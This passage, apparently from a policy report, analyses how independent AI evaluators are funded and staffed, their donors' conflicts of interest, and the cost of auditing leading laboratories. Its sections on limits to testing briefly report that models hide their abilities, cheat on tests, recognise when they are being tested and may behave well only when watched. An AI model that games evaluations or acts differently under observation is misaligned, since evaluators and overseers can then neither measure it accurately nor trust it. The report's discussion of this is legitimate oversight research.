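The alternatives that Curi describes have problems too. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients and has few links to effective altruism, but it relies on the client-pays model. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. They have the expertise, but each would have a commercial reason to find fault with the other. A former Trump adviser proposed bringing in the programmer John Carmack, but one person could not examine every laboratory.

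In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht thinks the ties are dangerous mainly because opponents of regulation can exploit them. A finding may be correct and still fail to persuade a legislator who has learned who funds its authors. Leicht would separate technical testing from political advocacy. Evaluators would become ordinary, less mission-driven companies, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire and direct them.

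This would make evaluators look less like campaigners and put someone other than the laboratory in charge of hiring them. But an evaluator with less of a mission might struggle to keep staff who could earn more at a laboratory. The groups that hired the evaluators would also need money, and some of it would probably come from the same donors.

### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, though it does not reduce the pressure on the person writing the report. Transluce shows that an evaluator can publish uncomfortable figures without much trouble. Such disclosures would be more useful if evaluators also gave the number of large donors and identified those with significant stakes in AI companies.

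Recusal removes that pressure when the conflict belongs to one person. An evaluator can move someone with a job offer from Anthropic to a study of Google. When the conflict involves a third of the evaluator's revenue, the whole organisation has it, and the equivalent of recusal is to let a different evaluator do the work. That requires more than a handful of qualified evaluators. Laboratories could still bring in several at once, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends in its letter, and encourage them to publish their disagreements. Evaluators with different donors are less likely to be wrong in the same direction.

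Contracts can also limit job offers. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to protect a laboratory's secrets. A cooling-off period would also protect the evaluation if it stopped the laboratory under review from hiring the evaluator for a year afterwards. The evaluator would lose the chance to work there during that year, so employers might have to offer higher salaries in return.

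The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, so an evaluator that takes its grants doesn't have to check where each of the foundation's donors works. METR applies a similar rule to its own donors.

Both rules cover donors' employers but not their investments. METR would have to turn down $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic, yet it lists Schmidt Sciences and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Schmidt and Tallinn, who fund them, were early investors in Anthropic. Neither works at a laboratory, so METR isn't breaking its rule. But a shareholder with a very large stake has more to lose from an unfavorable report than almost any employee, and a rule about ownership would address that larger conflict. METR could, for example, refuse money from anyone who has more than a tenth of their wealth in a single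 AI company.

Coefficient Giving donates its equity in AI firms to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. If one of the firms does well, Coefficient doesn't gain money for its own AI grants, and the charity that benefits has no part in judging AI companies. However, the practice doesn't cover the personal investments of the people who supply most of Coefficient's money.

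Anthropic's founders and staff could copy the idea by giving their shares to global health charities, while donors with no stake in an AI lab moved an equal sum from global health to AI evaluation. Evaluators would receive the same amount without depending on Anthropic's shareholders. This would require donors willing to make the exchange, and few donors without stakes have anything close to $37.8 billion.

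Evaluators will probably find it hard to avoid wealth made at AI labs altogether, but a pooled fund could make it safer to accept. Lab employees would give their shares irrevocably, and the fund would sell them at once and spend the proceeds over ten years, with no donor on its board. Donors could not threaten to withdraw next year's grant, and a fall in Anthropic's share price would not reduce the evaluators' budgets. Some donors may not want to give up all say over the money.

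## What independent auditing costs and how fast it can grow

A pooled fund can make money safer for evaluators to accept, but it helps only if they can use the money to carry out audits. The best-known evaluators raised far more in 2026 than they used to spend, and they now seem to need qualified staff and access more than money, though newer organisations still need funding.

### Budgets and staff

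METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, roughly twice the $8.2 million it spent in all of 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In late 2025, METR told supporters that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. It raised much more than that. An August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in commitments raised in six months.

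| Organisation | Earlier yearly figure | Latest large funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Spent $8.2 million in 2024 | About $71 million in commitments, 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Spent $2.9 million in 2024 | Over $70 million for two years |
| Epoch AI | $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 | $68 million for three years |
| AVERI | Launched in January 2026 | $7.5 million at launch, towards $13 million for two years |

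Epoch AI lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of the $68 million and presumably the first year's share. It also invests some of its savings in semiconductor and AI shares, as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it has more to spend if AI booms. This is a reasonable hedge against rising salaries, but it gives an organisation that tests AI models a small stake in the industry. Transluce is not in the table because it discloses its income as percentages.

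METR's staff has grown much more slowly than its funding. The whole team was about 25 people around early 2025, according to METR's *Senior Software Engineer* job advert. METR now lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff. Hiring lags behind fundraising, so part of the gap may close in 2027.

### Why an auditor costs almost half a million dollars a year

AVERI's target of $13 million for 14 staff over two years works out to about $464,000 per person per year. That figure covers AVERI's other expenses as well as salaries. At that rate, the $7.5 million it had at launch would support the full team for about 14 months.

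METR used to be cheaper, at roughly $330,000 per person in 2024 if it had about 25 staff. About half of its total spending that year was on salaries, and its highest-paid employee earned $243,560.

Costs have risen mainly because auditors compete with laboratories for staff. METR's *Careers* page promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs". In March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertised a salary of $250,000 to $450,000. By June, METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, apparently the same job, offered $286,000 to $503,000. A $10 million salary budget would have paid for 28 researchers at the midpoint of the first range but only 25 at the midpoint of the second. In another copy of *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR offers exceptional researchers pay "much higher" than its stated range.

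The midpoint of the June range is about $395,000. If benefits, payroll taxes, office space and support staff add 30 percent, a typical technical employee costs about $513,000 a year. AVERI's figure is therefore plausible, and may be low for an organisation made up mostly of engineers.

Donors can do little about the cost of skilled auditors, because the laboratories set the salaries. Kahn reported that few people combine the technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away. Brundage proposed building "dream teams" from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. Mixed teams should also be cheaper, because an accountant who checks whether a company followed its own release procedure does not need a machine-learning researcher's salary. They would help less with judging whether a model is hiding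 its abilities.

The tests are getting expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes a request to the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

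Comparisons with human experts are another growing expense. METR measures the difficulty of many tasks by how long people need to finish them, and most of its original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. If an evaluator pays experts $100 an hour and has three people attempt each of 50 tasks, the total is $120,000 for eight-hour tasks and $3 million for 200-hour tasks.

Evaluators also have to protect what laboratories show them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators would need better security even if they carried out few audits, so the burden is heavier for small organisations.

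### What Redwood's accounts show

One year's accounts can make an evaluator look much richer or poorer than it is. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites Redwood Research as an example of fragile funding because its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Both figures match the tax data in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, but the other years help explain them.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
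|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

American charities generally record an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if the money is for several years. A charity can therefore report a large surplus in the first year and losses afterwards while spending as planned. In 2021, Redwood raised almost six times what it spent. At the end of 2024, it still had enough for more than two years at its 2024 rate of spending.

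Grant timing does not explain everything, though. Redwood's spending fell by 77 percent in 2024, and its filing for the previous year lists four technical staff who left during 2023. Related organisations also paid three of its leaders that year, so some of its work may have moved elsewhere. Redwood did shrink, but by much less than its revenue of $22,060 suggests.

The new grant could distort the accounts in the other direction. If Redwood records the full $70 million in 2026, its yearly income will look enormous, and it could collapse again in 2027 even if no donor leaves. Spread evenly over two years, the grant is worth $35 million a year, 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024 and almost three times the most it has spent in any year. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covers gives a much better idea of an evaluator's resources than its latest revenue does.

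### Is money still the main limit?

The case for more money is that it pays for scarce staff, as METR argued in its fundraising post. METR reported hiring researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer in the first half of 2026, and it credited both donors' support and strong interest from candidates.

In May, someone who had helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund challenged Coefficient's view that grantmakers' time was the bottleneck. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He couldn't see why funders would leave money unspent for lack of staff to investigate if they already knew of such opportunities.

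A Coefficient grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It might be looking for other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient. It might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to beat Coefficient's other options. Coefficient might have funded it recently, or it might be in a queue that nobody has had time to reach. Only the last two reasons are about grantmakers' time.

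The argument is now out of date for METR, which has raised $71 million, seven times what the commenter suggested. A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts new evaluators more, since they take more of Coefficient's staff time per dollar. The same recruitment post lists additional specialised third-party auditors among the projects Coefficient wants but has not received good applications for. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, so each would have to handle an average of about $23 million of the $1 billion expected for 2026.

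*Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for giving budgets to part-time grantmakers, because many people's first $100,000 of grants would do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Such grants could fund a new evaluator's first prototype, but they would not fund a team that has to stay inside a laboratory for years.

Coefficient Giving is trying to address the shortage of new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, which looks for founders and calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". It uses talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. Its smallest tier of funding goes up to $2 million and the next up to $20 million. At AVERI's cost per person, the minimum of $200,000 would pay one employee for about five months, while $200 million from the top tier would pay 144 people for three years.

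No evaluator has close to 144 auditors, so an offer on that scale depends on whether money can draw people out of other jobs. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. If they left to become auditors, expertise would move from the companies to the auditing field, but the new auditors would have conflicts of interest because of their former colleagues and their shares. Hiring from another evaluator adds nobody to the field. METR's staff page, for example, now includes Ryan Greenblatt, whom Coefficient described in September as Redwood's chief scientist.

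### Limits that a grant cannot remove

Several testers told Axios that laboratories were giving them far less time with new models, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap stopped them from running large tests before release. An evaluator with twice the budget would hit the same cap. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said these problems arise because access is voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said.

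Money also has little effect on what an evaluator may publish, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. More funding could even make access scarcer if it brings in many new evaluators to compete for the few places laboratories offer.

Models are also becoming harder to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR had already acknowledged in an August job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that models were close to the top of what its best-known test could measure. Chan told Axios that models also cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

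A grant can pay for longer tasks and better software, but it can't guarantee that anyone will work out how to test a model that behaves well only when watched. AI doesn't yet help much with designing tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. If this changes, evaluators could expand their work much faster without hiring, but for now they need experienced people to decide what to measure.

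Some weaknesses come from limited capacity, which money can fix. METR said in an August advert that its evaluations are not yet run with the "scale, reliability, and speed" that a formal role in regulation would require. More engineers and better infrastructure would help. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, so that others do not have to build their own.

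Another $10 million would therefore probably achieve more at a capable new evaluator than at METR, which still needs to hire people to use the money it already has. It would achieve the least at an evaluator that no laboratory will let in.

### What it would cost to audit every leading laboratory

Nobody has audited a laboratory continuously, so any estimate of the cost depends on assumptions. The table assumes six people on site for the small and middle versions, the number reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and 15 for the large one. In the middle and large versions, an equal number work elsewhere, building tests, analysing data and handling security and legal questions. The amounts for tests and computing are guesses based on the prices above. The table also assumes, based on the Gujarat experiment, that a second evaluator repeats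 a fifth of the work, which adds 20 percent to the cost.

| Yearly cost per laboratory | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Cost per person | $464,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Total for staff | $2.8 million | $6.0 million | $18.0 million |
| New tests | $0.5 million | $2.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Computing | Free from the laboratory | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
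| Repeats by a second evaluator | None | $1.8 million | $5.6 million |
| **Total** | **$3.3 million** | **$10.8 million** | **$33.6 million** |
| **Total for five laboratories** | **$16 million** | **$54 million** | **$168 million** |

The small version would cost close to the "several million dollars a year" that Brundage and colleagues expect for each of their two highest levels of assurance. The audit would be thin, because six people would have to cover every model and safeguard at a company with thousands of employees, and they would depend on the laboratory for computing power. The middle version is probably closer to what a serious audit needs. Staff account for about two-thirds of its direct cost, so a 10 percent rise in pay would add about $3.6 million a year across five laboratories.

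Donors could afford the middle version, which would take about 3 percent of the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The laboratories could afford it even more easily, since the smallest contribution proposed for the AI Assessment Fund, $9.5 million a year, would nearly cover one company's audit.

Finding the people would be harder. Five teams of 12, plus 20% more for the repeats, come to 72 full-time staff, almost three times the number of technical staff that METR names. Many of METR's researchers are also busy with other work. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant, which gives a rough guide to how fast a well-funded organisation can expand. If auditing teams grew at a similar pace from a base of 25 people, they would reach 72 in late 2029. Several evaluators growing at once could get there sooner if they did not recruit mainly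 from one another.
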